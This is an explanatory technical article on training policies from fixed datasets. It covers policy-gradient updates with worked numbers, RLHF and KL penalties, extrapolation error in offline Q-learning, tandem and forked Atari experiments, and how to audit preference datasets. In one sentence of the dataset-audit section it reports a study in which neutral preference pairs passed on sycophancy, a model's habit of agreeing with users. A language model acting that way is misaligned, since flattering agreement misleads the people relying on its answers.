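# Training a policy from a fixed dataset: how offline preference methods and offline RL make up for missing on-policy samples and reward scores

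## What online training gets from its own samples

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for the quality of each, and changes to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In ordinary, online RL, the model trains on outputs it has just produced. Offline training uses a dataset collected earlier, without testing what the model would produce now. There are practical reasons to accept this restriction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where no hospital could let a half-trained system treat patients but treatment histories already exist; in dialogue, every trial needs a live human on the other side. How much this restriction hurts training depends on what online training gets from its own samples.

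The policy is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. For a robot arm, the situation is a physical state and the action is a movement. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. The reward is a number that scores an action. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the actions in the data, such as an older copy of the model, a different model or a physician.

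A sample is on-policy if the current policy drew it and off-policy if any other distribution did, including the same policy a few updates ago. Off-policy training is not always offline. Levine and colleagues explain that many off-policy algorithms store past experience in a buffer and keep adding to it as the policy changes, whereas offline training uses a fixed buffer. For language models, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places training on a scale according to the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. Training is online if that model is refreshed after every update, offline if it is never refreshed, and semi-online for anything in between.

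### One step, with numbers

The simplest online methods are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward. The policy generates responses, and a reward function scores them. The trainer then subtracts a baseline from each score, usually an estimate of the policy's average reward in that situation. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse the response did than average. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, and the updated policy generates the next batch. For language models, one common baseline is the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, as in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

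Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards 1, 0 and −1. The mean reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.4. The policy stores a raw score, or logit, for each response, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. For such a policy, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the exact update as

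change in logit = step size × probability × (reward − mean reward).

With a step size of 1 this gives:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.30 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.16 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.10 | −1 | −1.4 | −0.14 | 0.08 |

The mean reward rises from 0.40 to about 0.53. B's reward is not negative, but B loses probability because the policy's average reward was already higher. C is a much worse response than B, but B's logit falls slightly further because the policy produces B four times as often.

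A trainer can't run this exact version on a language model, because there are far too many possible responses to score. The practical version draws one response, observes its reward and updates on that alone. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives this rule for a bandit, a problem with a single situation and a fixed set of actions. Without a baseline, a draw of A moves the three logits by +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. A draw of B changes nothing, since its reward is zero. A draw of C moves them by +0.5, +0.4 and −0.9. Weighted by the probabilities of each draw (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1), these moves average to +0.30, −0.16 and −0.14, exactly the values in the table's column.

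Those weights are the whole reason for sampling on-policy. Sampling applies them automatically, because the current policy produces A half the time and C a tenth of the time. If the responses came instead from a stored file with equal shares of A, B and C, the same rule would move their logits by +0.33, 0 and −0.33 on average. That step would leave B at 0.34 and C at 0.06, where the exact step gives 0.31 and 0.08. It would lower the probability of B, which the policy produces often, too little and that of C, which it seldom produces, too much. Reweighting the stored samples can correct this in principle, provided someone recorded how likely the behaviour policy was to produce them. Subtracting a constant baseline changes the individual steps but not the average on-policy step. With 0.4 subtracted, for example, a draw of B lowers B's own logit by 0.24 instead of leaving it unchanged.

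### How errors correct themselves

If the policy instead starts with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for the same three responses, the worst response, C, is the most likely. The mean reward is −0.4 and C's advantage is −0.6. One exact step cuts C's probability from 0.50 to 0.39, a drop of 11 percentage points, compared with two in the first example. The policy's most frequent mistakes get the strongest correction because it samples them often, and each low score from the reward function makes them less likely.

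Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this corrective feedback and describe it for a learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value. If the learner picks an action because its estimate is too high, it observes the action's true reward and lowers the estimate. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) makes the same point and adds that this self-correction is absent offline, where such errors can grow unchecked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that online RL can do harm by trying things, while offline RL can do harm because it cannot check its guesses about things it has not tried.

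Online sampling is limited because a policy can seldom reinforce a good response that it seldom produces. In the example with the bad start, most of the probability taken from C went to the mediocre B, which rose from 0.40 to 0.49, while A, the best response, rose only from 0.10 to 0.12. Mei and colleagues' 2020 paper has a more extreme case, with three actions whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Started at probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 steps. Started at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to get away, even with exact gradients. The 2023 paper proves that the sampled version, with a constant step size, eventually finds the best action with probability one, because no action's probability shrinks fast enough for the policy to stop trying it altogether. The theorem covers a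 small set of actions with no tied rewards and unlimited time. It gives little assurance for a language model, where a good response may be so improbable that no practical number of samples would contain it.

The correction also depends on the score being right, and for language models a trustworthy score is harder to supply than fresh samples. Kumar and colleagues show that Q-learning, a family of methods that estimates the long-run value of each action, may not get this correction even when it trains online. Q-learning fits each estimate to a target that itself includes an estimate of what comes next. In their seven-state example, shaped like a tree, the errors start at the leaves, which the policy visits least, and spread to the states above. Visiting those upper states more often does not help, because their targets are wrong. They also prove that for some problems the number of updates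 needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, even when the learner has every possible transition to train on.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

There is no ready-made reward function for most of what people want from a chatbot, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds one from human judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to make InstructGPT, in three steps that became the standard recipe.

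Labellers first write model answers, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate them. Next the developers sample several responses per prompt, labellers rank them, and the developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to a prompt and response. Finally the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, updates the policy. Ouyang and colleagues had about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the RL step, and the RL prompts had no human labels.

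The reward model usually learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(reward 1 − reward 2), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With the rewards from the example, people would prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. Training picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between rewards affect these probabilities, so adding 10 to every reward for a prompt would fit the choices equally well. It wouldn't affect the policy either, because subtracting the mean removes the 10.

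RLHF adds one more term, which keeps the policy near a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues replace the reward with

reward − β × log( policy probability / reference probability ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy to the reference. In general

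KL(P || Q) = sum over all responses of P × log( P / Q ),

and the order matters, because the first distribution supplies the weights. Take the reference to be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and suppose the policy has moved to 0.899, 0.001 and 0.1, so that it has all but dropped B. Then KL(policy || reference), known as the reverse KL, is 0.52, while KL(reference || policy), the forward KL, is 2.10. Exchange the two distributions, so that the policy often produces a response which the reference almost never gives, and the values exchange too: the reverse KL is now 2.10. The RLHF penalty is therefore lenient towards a policy that narrows down to some of the reference's answers and severe towards one that takes up outputs foreign to the reference.

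The penalty is deliberately severe because a reward model is reliable only near the responses it learned from. Ziegler and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty, along with keeping the outputs varied and, in their style tasks, coherent. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy's outputs close to the samples the reward model was trained on.

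Estimating the reverse KL requires samples from the policy because it weights each response by the policy's probability of producing it. In the first case above, averaging the same log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference gives −2.10, which is the forward KL with its sign reversed and cannot be a distance because it is negative. Such an average would also miss any response that the policy has started producing but the stored data lack. A fixed dataset is enough for a forward KL. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that fitting a model to data by maximum likelihood amounts to minimizing the forward KL from the data to the model. Their general objective for fine-tuning combines a forward term that pulls the policy towards the data with a reverse term, measured on the policy's own samples, that keeps it near the reference.

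### What the fresh scores contain

The RL step samples new responses, but their scores come from existing human judgements. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million sampled responses using 60,000 human comparisons. A reward model fitted to those comparisons scored each response by predicting what a labeller would have said. Swamy and colleagues use information theory to argue that passing preference data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy creates none. Online training still tends to outperform offline training in practice, for reasons that are not obvious.

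Online training gains new information about human preferences only if people label new responses. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect comparisons of the latest policy's outputs and use them to retrain the reward model and then the policy, although most of their own comparisons were of outputs from the supervised models. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) observes that querying human raters during training is expensive, so developers typically train the reward model on stored preferences and use it to score new responses.

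Ziegler and colleagues tested how much fresh labels add. Both arms of the experiment trained the policy with RL on its own samples. In one arm, the reward model learned only from responses of the original model. In the other, labellers kept judging new responses, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time. On two style tasks, with 5,000 labels per arm, there was practically no difference. The models were tiny by today's standards, so the figures are of historical interest, but the design separates the effect of fresh labels from that of fresh responses, which later comparisons often fail to do.

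Sources define "online" and "offline" differently. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls RLHF online when developers collect additional preference data during training, and offline when the preferences are fixed in advance. By that definition, a run that generates new responses and scores them with a frozen reward model is offline, though Lanchantin and colleagues would call it online. From here on, training counts as offline only if it neither generates nor scores anything new.

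### Two separate shortages

Offline methods thus lack both samples of the learner's own outputs and scores for them. How much of each is missing depends on the setting.

| Setting | Outputs used in training | Information about their quality |
|---|---|---|
| Online RL with a true reward | The current policy's | The actual reward |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | The current policy's | A predicted reward |
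| Offline RL for control | The behaviour policy's | The actual reward of the logged actions |
| Offline preference training | The behaviour policy's | Which of two responses someone preferred |

Offline training can lack both on-policy samples and reward scores, and supplying one does not make up for the lack of the other. A developer who has only preference pairs can still sample from the policy during training and compute its KL divergence from the reference. This measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has improved. The developer could also run a reward model over the stored responses to find how much better one scored than the other, which the preference label does not show. But those scores do not cover responses that the policy has come to favour and that are missing from the dataset.

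Lanchantin and colleagues ran experiments that come close to isolating the effect of the missing samples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. In the offline run, the starting model generated all the responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst of each group to form a pair. The online run used the same loss and reward model, but the current policy generated the responses. Neither run used new human labels. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following judged by another language model, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons, the offline run 53.2% and the online run 83.1%. A different judge gave 21.3%, 38.3% and 60.1%, a smaller gap in the same direction. The gap was also smaller in mathematics, where a program checked each answer instead of a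 reward model predicting its quality. Accuracy on the Math500 test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% in the offline run, and to between 57% and 59% in the online and semi-online runs. The offline responses in these experiments came from the model that training started from, which is the most favourable case for offline data. Responses written by another model may be much further from what the policy would produce.

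## What goes wrong when the dataset is fixed

A policy that copied its dataset exactly would do no better than the behaviour policy that produced the data. To do better, it has to act differently, so offline training must estimate the results of actions the behaviour policy did not take. Levine and colleagues describe these estimates as answers to "what if" questions. Standard machine learning is poorly suited to such questions because it assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. When that assumption fails, the problem is called distribution shift.

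Suppose a dataset records a cautious driver who brakes early at every junction. A policy that brakes later takes actions that the dataset lacks, which is a shift in actions. As a result, it also arrives at junctions at speeds the driver never reached there, which is a shift in states. The shifts can compound, because an unfamiliar state makes a poor action more likely, and a poor action can lead to an even less familiar state.

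### How mistakes build up over a run

Imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert and rewards play no part, gives the simplest measure of this build-up. Levine and colleagues consider a case that ought to be easier than offline RL, because the trainer knows the best action for every state in the dataset. The policy learns from these labels by ordinary supervised learning. On new states of the same kind as the training states, it picks a wrong action with probability ε. Over a run of H steps (H is the horizon), the expected number of mistakes is at most

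C + H² × ε,

where C is a constant. Now suppose that the trainer can let the learned policy act, collect the states it reaches and obtain the best action for each of those as well. If the policy's error rate on its own states is ε, the bound falls to

C + H × ε.

With ε = 0.01, H = 100 and C left out, the first expression gives 100 mistakes and the second gives 1. A run of 100 steps cannot contain more than 100 mistakes, so the first guarantee holds for any policy.

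The square arises because the policy can make a mistake at any of the H steps, and each mistake can lead to up to H more. Once the policy has left the states it trained on, the error rate of ε no longer applies. In a bad case, the policy errs with probability 0.01 at each step until its first mistake, and then at every step after that. It averages about 0.5 mistakes in a run of 10 steps and about 37 in a run of 100, which is about seventy times as many. A policy that recovered immediately after each mistake would average 0.1 mistakes in 10 steps and 1 in 100.

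Levine and colleagues call both bounds the best possible, but this refers to the worst case. Where a mistake has no lasting effect, or where the dataset shows how to recover from one, a policy trained on fixed data can do much better than the H² bound. The comparison also assumes the same ε on the expert's states and the policy's own states, though the policy's own may be harder to learn.

The better bound also requires an expert that can name the best action in any state the policy reaches. Both bounds come from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which introduced the correction procedure under the name DAgger. Its tests included a racing game with a human expert and Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. In both bounds, error is measured by wrong actions. Later work uses other measures. *Is Behavior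 Cloning All You Need?* (2024), for example, analyses a version of DAgger with the logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. Because the measures differ, an ε from one analysis cannot simply be used in the other.

### Q-functions and bootstrapping

In offline RL the dataset has rewards in place of expert labels, and the trainer must work out from them which actions were good. Many methods do this with a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward that the policy can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, often 0.99, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its size. The Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

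Q(s, a) = expected value of [ reward + γ × Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there.

The dataset is a list of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For every transition, the trainer uses the current estimate of Q to compute the right-hand side of the equation, called the target, and moves Q(s, a) towards it. If the recorded reward is 1 and the estimate for the next state and action is 20, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. Using one estimate in the target for another is called bootstrapping, and each such update is a backup. In Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in s′.

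A stored transition supplies everything in the target except a′, which comes from the current policy and may be an action that nobody ever took in s′. Levine and colleagues conclude that this shift in actions does harm during training, because it corrupts the targets, while the shift in states does harm only once the policy is deployed. During training, the standard algorithms evaluate Q only in states from the dataset.

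Keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy limits both. If the KL divergence between the two policies is at most δ in every state, the divergence between their state distributions is at most O(δ / (1 − γ)²). With γ = 0.99, the factor 1 / (1 − γ)² is 10,000. Levine and colleagues describe the bound as very loose in practice, and add that the restriction may reduce performance considerably because every policy close to a poor behaviour policy may also be poor.

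### Extrapolation error

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) defines extrapolation error as the unrealistic values that a learner assigns to unfamiliar state-action pairs. The most direct cause is missing data, because the network's estimate for an absent pair depends on whatever similar examples the dataset contains. Sparse data also cause errors when an action's outcome is partly random, since a few recorded outcomes may not be typical. Finally, training usually samples the dataset uniformly, so the network fits best the actions that the behaviour policy took most often, even if the current policy seldom takes them. Reweighting the samples can help with this last problem, but it cannot supply missing state-action pairs.

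A small example in the same paper shows that the error can arise from flawless data. There are two states, s0 and s1, and two actions, a0 and a1, and the only reward is 1 for taking a1 in s0. The best policy alternates, taking a1 in s0 and a0 in s1, and the dataset contains one record of each. The learner estimates an action's value in any state by averaging the records of that action, giving more weight to records from similar states. With only one record per action, each action gets the same value in both states. For γ = 0.99, those values are 50.25 for a1 and 49.75 for a0. Both are correct in the state where the action was recorded, but a1 also has the higher value in s1, so the learner takes it there and earns nothing.

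Extrapolation error can go in either direction, but taking a maximum picks out the estimates that are too high. Suppose that a state has ten untested actions, all with a true value of 0, and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, yet the largest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, and that is the one Q-learning puts into its target. If the same thing happens in every state that follows, the bias of the largest estimate tends towards the solution of

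bias = 1.54 + 0.99 × bias,

which is 154. It reaches about 15 after ten backups and 98 after a hundred. If no single reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a true value above 100, so the bias alone can end up larger than any achievable result.

Real errors may do less harm than those in the example. If all ten estimates were wrong by the same amount, taking the largest would add no further bias, and data near the untested actions would make the errors smaller. The example also assumes that errors persist, which can happen offline because there is no corrective feedback. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can be useful online, because they lead the policy to explore actions whose values are uncertain.

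Uncorrected overestimates can produce what looks like overfitting. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which an algorithm learned from stored data to make a simulated animal, HalfCheetah, run. Its performance rose at first and then fell sharply as training continued. More data should reduce ordinary overfitting, but a larger dataset did not generally prevent this fall, because the targets got worse with every round of training.

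### A second agent on another agent's data

Off-policy algorithms are supposed to learn from data that any policy collected. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested this with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose actions with high estimated Q. The main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each condition, one agent gathered a million transitions, and a second agent with different random starting weights trained on them without acting in the environment.

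| Condition | Source of the data | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything the first agent experienced during its own training, with heavy random noise added to its actions for variety | Worse than the first agent; highly unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | The first agent's growing store of experience, from which both agents learned at the same time | Worse than the first agent in every trial; diverging value estimates, while the first agent's stayed stable |
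| Imitation | A fully trained agent acting as an expert | Failed to learn; value estimates diverged rapidly |

The researchers ran each condition with five random seeds. They compared the value estimates with actual returns, which they measured by starting from stored states and actions and running the current policy to the end of the episode. They also ran experiments on two simulated robots besides Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

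The second agent did worst on the expert's data, which contained only good behaviour. It soon took actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value and the dataset had no examples of them failing. Poor data worked better when it covered more of the task. The same algorithm learned from just 5,000 steps of random actions on two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Those tasks are small enough for random actions to cover most of what matters, which would not be true of Hopper.

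In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) found similar failures in nine Atari games. They trained a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which applies Q-learning with a neural network, for 10 million steps. They then used this single, partly trained policy to collect 10 million new transitions, with some random actions mixed in. When trained on this dataset, DQN and two of its variants generally scored below the noisy policy that had collected it, and drops in score coincided with diverging value estimates. BCQ, a method that limits the policy to actions resembling the data, did best, but in most games it only matched the partly trained policy without the random actions.

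Standard algorithms sometimes succeed offline. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues point to earlier work in which similar methods came close to online performance on Atari, using 50 million transitions from a DQN agent's entire training history. That dataset was larger, and it was also more varied because it came from many successive policies, so the contrast doesn't show how much size and variety each mattered. Levine and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further online training improved it considerably.

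### The tandem experiments

The concurrent condition is the most puzzling of the three, since both agents learned from the same data and only one succeeded. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tried to explain this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They based their setup on a 1963 psychology experiment that coupled the movements of two young animals, so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. In the "tandem" version, an active agent plays the game and learns from its experience, and a passive agent learns from the same experience. The two agents have the same architecture but different random starting weights, and they train on identical batches in the same order.

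Both agents used Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimation by choosing the next action with one network and estimating that action's value with an older copy. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn what the active agent learned. The gap also appeared in small control tasks and with a more elaborate agent.

After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average across the games. Their value estimates tended to agree for the action the active agent would take, but less so for the other actions, which rarely appeared in the data. In roughly 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent also heavily overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training. Failure was far more common, so this overestimation cannot fully explain it.

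Ostrovski and colleagues examined the causes mostly on four games, two easy (Breakout and Pong) and two harder (Seaquest and Space Invaders). To test the role of bootstrapping, they computed the passive agent's targets with the active agent's networks, so that both agents had the same inputs and targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but the performance gap narrowed only slightly, and the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the errors but is not their root cause.

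#### Starting from a well-trained copy

Passive training can fail even when the agent already plays well and doesn't have to learn from scratch. In the "forked" experiments, the researchers trained an agent normally for a while and then copied it, weights included. The original stopped learning and kept playing to generate data, and the copy trained on those data. The copy's performance collapsed rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though the data came from a policy identical to its own starting point. When it trained on the original's last million stored transitions instead, the decline was similar but slower. Those transitions came from many successive versions of the policy and so included a somewhat wider range of actions.

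The collapse also happened without bootstrapping. In one variant, the copy learned by regression to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. Its predictions became accurate on the data, but when the policy chose the action with the highest prediction, it failed as badly as before, because the predictions for rarely taken actions were wrong and some were too high. When training started from random weights instead of the copied ones, the policy never played better than chance.

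This finding complicates the advice to train on on-policy data. The stored games were on-policy for the copy when training began, but each update changed which actions it would take. The result can be stable only if the dataset covers the policy that training will produce, which nobody knows in advance.

#### What narrowed the gap

The passive agent performed better relative to the active agent when the active agent took more random actions. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference because it did not add new action choices to the data. A larger store of past experience helped somewhat, mostly by delaying the decline. Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, which rules out too little training as the cause.

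The other cause was the network's tendency to generalize. When the passive agent used all the active agent's layers except the last and trained only that one, it performed about as well as the active agent. The gap also shrank greatly, and in some games closed, when the passive agent learned to reproduce the active agent's values for every action, including those not taken. An identical network could therefore represent a good policy in those games, but the recorded transitions lacked information about the other actions. The effect of network size is unclear, because the paper's main text reports that wider networks reduce the gap and deeper ones increase it, while its appendix reports the opposite.

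The most effective remedy was to train the passive agent partly on its own experience. In this test both agents played, and the passive one trained on a mixture of both agents' games. When 10% to 20% of the data was its own, the gap shrank substantially, and at half the gap disappeared. Even a modest share restored some corrective feedback. Ostrovski and colleagues left a fuller study of the right proportion to later work, and results from four Atari games don't show what share another system would need.

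Ostrovski and colleagues propose the "working conjecture" that deep RL for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless strong regularization or some other built-in constraint stabilizes it. Their experiments support this for Q-learning agents without such safeguards. The good Atari results with 50 million varied transitions are evidence against a sweeping version of the conjecture, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the size of that dataset explains why those results differ from theirs.

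### What carries over to language models

A language model that answers a single prompt faces a simpler problem than a robot does. At each step, the state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The next state is the same text with that token added, so the trainer can work out exactly which state any choice would lead to. The trainer still doesn't know how good the finished response would be.

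The shift in states still occurs, because each token changes the prefix that the model must continue. Offline training teaches the model to continue prefixes written by the behaviour policy, but in use the model continues its own. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the response outside familiar text, about 63% of 100-token responses will leave familiar text at some point. The harm depends on whether the model can recover. An odd choice of adjective may do no harm, but a wrong sign in the second line of a calculation can make everything after it wrong, which is the situation the H² bound describes. If the whole response is treated as one action, as in the three-response example, the shift is still present but appears entirely as unfamiliar responses.

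Overestimation is milder in DPO and similar methods. They train no Q-function and do no bootstrapping, so a bias of 1.54 cannot grow to 154 through repeated backups. The selection effect remains wherever a learned score guides the choice. When a reward model picks the best of ten unfamiliar responses that are equally good, it will overrate the winner by 1.54 if its errors are like those in the earlier example, but this error occurs only once per response.

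The forked agents collapsed under plain regression, so a good starting model can deteriorate on a fixed dataset even without bootstrapping. Offline preference training usually starts from a capable model too, but it commonly includes a pull towards the reference policy, which those agents lacked. We can't determine from Atari results how much protection this gives. A language-model version of the tandem test bears more directly on whether offline training is enough.

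When a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, the next state depends on responses from outside the model, so the trainer cannot work it out from the model's action alone. For example, a log might show a coding agent opening a file and editing it, when the new policy would run the tests first. The trainer can compute how likely the policy is to issue that command, but without the test results it cannot tell what the policy would have seen or done next. Similarly, a dialogue log does not contain the other person's reply to a message that only the new policy would have sent. The trainer therefore has to deal with both unfamiliar actions and states it cannot reconstruct, often over many steps.

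## Checking what a dataset can support

Offline training collects no new data, so it is best to look for gaps in the dataset before training starts. The trainer should check, in this order, who produced the outputs, whether anyone recorded how probable they were, what kind of label they carry, how likely they are under the starting model, how large and reliable the differences in quality are, and which kinds of output are missing. Good documentation covers the first three, and the trainer has to measure the rest.

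### Where the outputs and labels came from

The outputs may come from one or more models, from people, or from both. A model's name does not fully identify the behaviour policy, because sampling settings and later selection also change the distribution of outputs. For example, suppose a curator drew four responses to each prompt and kept the best. If the best possible response had a 10% chance of appearing on each draw, it would make up about 34% of the records.

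Reweighting needs recorded behaviour probabilities, and even then a few very large weights can leave a small effective sample size. A trainer who still has the original model and its sampling settings can recompute missing probabilities, but this is rarely possible for human text or a closed model. The settings can change these probabilities substantially. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution and lowers the second token's probability to about 0.06. Preference training with DPO does not need behaviour probabilities.

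Labels may be scores, comparisons or success flags. A trainer can turn scores into comparisons but not the reverse, and a comparison doesn't show whether both responses were good or both bad. A success flag, such as whether a program passed its tests, does show this, but it doesn't rank one success above another. Flags also yield no pairs for a prompt on which every attempt failed. With a 10% success rate and four attempts per prompt, that happens on about 66% of prompts. Some datasets have no labels, only prompts with an expert's response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) calls these demonstration data. Developers use them for supervised fine-tuning, the imitation step of RLHF.

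### How likely the outputs are under the starting model

The starting model can compute the probability of every stored response without generating anything. For a long response this number is always tiny: 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Perplexity corrects for length:

perplexity = exp( −log probability of the response / number of tokens ).

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. It helps to compare the stored responses' perplexity under the starting model with that of the model's own responses to the same prompts. If the model's own responses have a perplexity near 2 and the stored responses are near 8, the data come from a very different distribution. An average can hide a few very improbable tokens, so it also helps to check the lowest token probabilities.

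*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a filter when training models that answer questions about images. It keeps a pair only if both responses have a perplexity below a threshold and the difference between their log-probabilities is within a set range. The paper also uses "on-policy" more loosely than usual, to mean any response with a non-trivial probability under the reference policy, even if that policy didn't generate it.

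Their case for the filter is partly doubtful. They argue that DPO can hardly learn from a preferred response that the reference policy would almost never produce, because the update vanishes. But the size of a DPO update depends on the two responses' implicit rewards, each of which is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's. The two policies are identical at the start of training, so every response has an implicit reward of zero, however improbable it is, and the pair gets a normal update. Low likelihood is still a concern because of the shift in states.

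The two responses in a pair may also differ in likelihood. *ξ-DPO* (2026) points out that the rejected response may start out more probable than the preferred one, so training has to reverse their order. The spread of these likelihood gaps varies between datasets, and a cutoff that suits one dataset can work poorly on another. On a dataset with small gaps, setting the cutoff at the 99.9th percentile sharply reduced performance and led to repetitive text. On one with large gaps, lowering it to the 95th percentile made results worse.

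### How large and reliable the quality differences are

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a single label is correct 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, as they do for A and B, but only 52% of the time when they differ by 0.1. A majority vote of three labellers raises the 73% to 82%. A trainer can estimate the label noise by having a second labeller judge a sample of the pairs.

Random errors partly cancel out over many pairs, but systematic ones do not, so if labellers favour long answers, more data will strengthen that preference in the policy. The same applies to any trait that differs consistently between the sources of the preferred and rejected responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs with neutral content can pass on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Swapping the models that supplied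 the preferred and rejected responses sharply changed the results. Checking prompt topics would not reveal this, so the trainer should also compare the preferred and rejected responses for length, tone and readiness to agree.

### Which outputs are absent

Coverage describes how well the data represent the outputs that a target policy would produce. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines the coefficient for a policy π as

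C(π) = largest value, over all states and actions, of ( frequency under π / frequency in the data distribution ).

For a language model answering one prompt, this coefficient is the largest ratio of the target policy's probability to the behaviour policy's for any response. A coefficient of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and higher values mean worse coverage. If the target policy can produce a response that the behaviour policy never produces, the coefficient is infinite.

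A guarantee may require this ratio to be bounded for every policy, for all policies within some KL divergence of the reference, or for only one good policy. In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the behaviour probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the reference policy is the same as the behaviour policy.

| Policies to cover | Largest ratio | Policy that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy | 10 | Always C |
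| All policies with a KL divergence from the reference of at most 0.69 | 5.8 | C 58% of the time |
| The best policy only | 2 | Always A |

The KL limit of 0.69 is just large enough to allow the policy that always answers A. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states the first two conditions formally and proves that DPO needs the first, while the second is enough for RLHF with online sampling. A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ratio. If the divergence is at most ε, a response with probability p under the policy can still have a ratio of up to about exp(ε / p). For example, a policy could raise a response's probability from 0.000045% to 1%, a ratio of about 22,000, with a total KL divergence of only 0.09.

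Covering one good policy is a much weaker requirement than covering all policies, which takes a highly exploratory dataset (*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that for offline RL with a finite number of states, the number of samples that suffices grows in proportion to the best policy's coefficient. If that coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the behaviour policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the coefficient depends on the best policy, which is unknown, so the trainer cannot compute the coefficient exactly.

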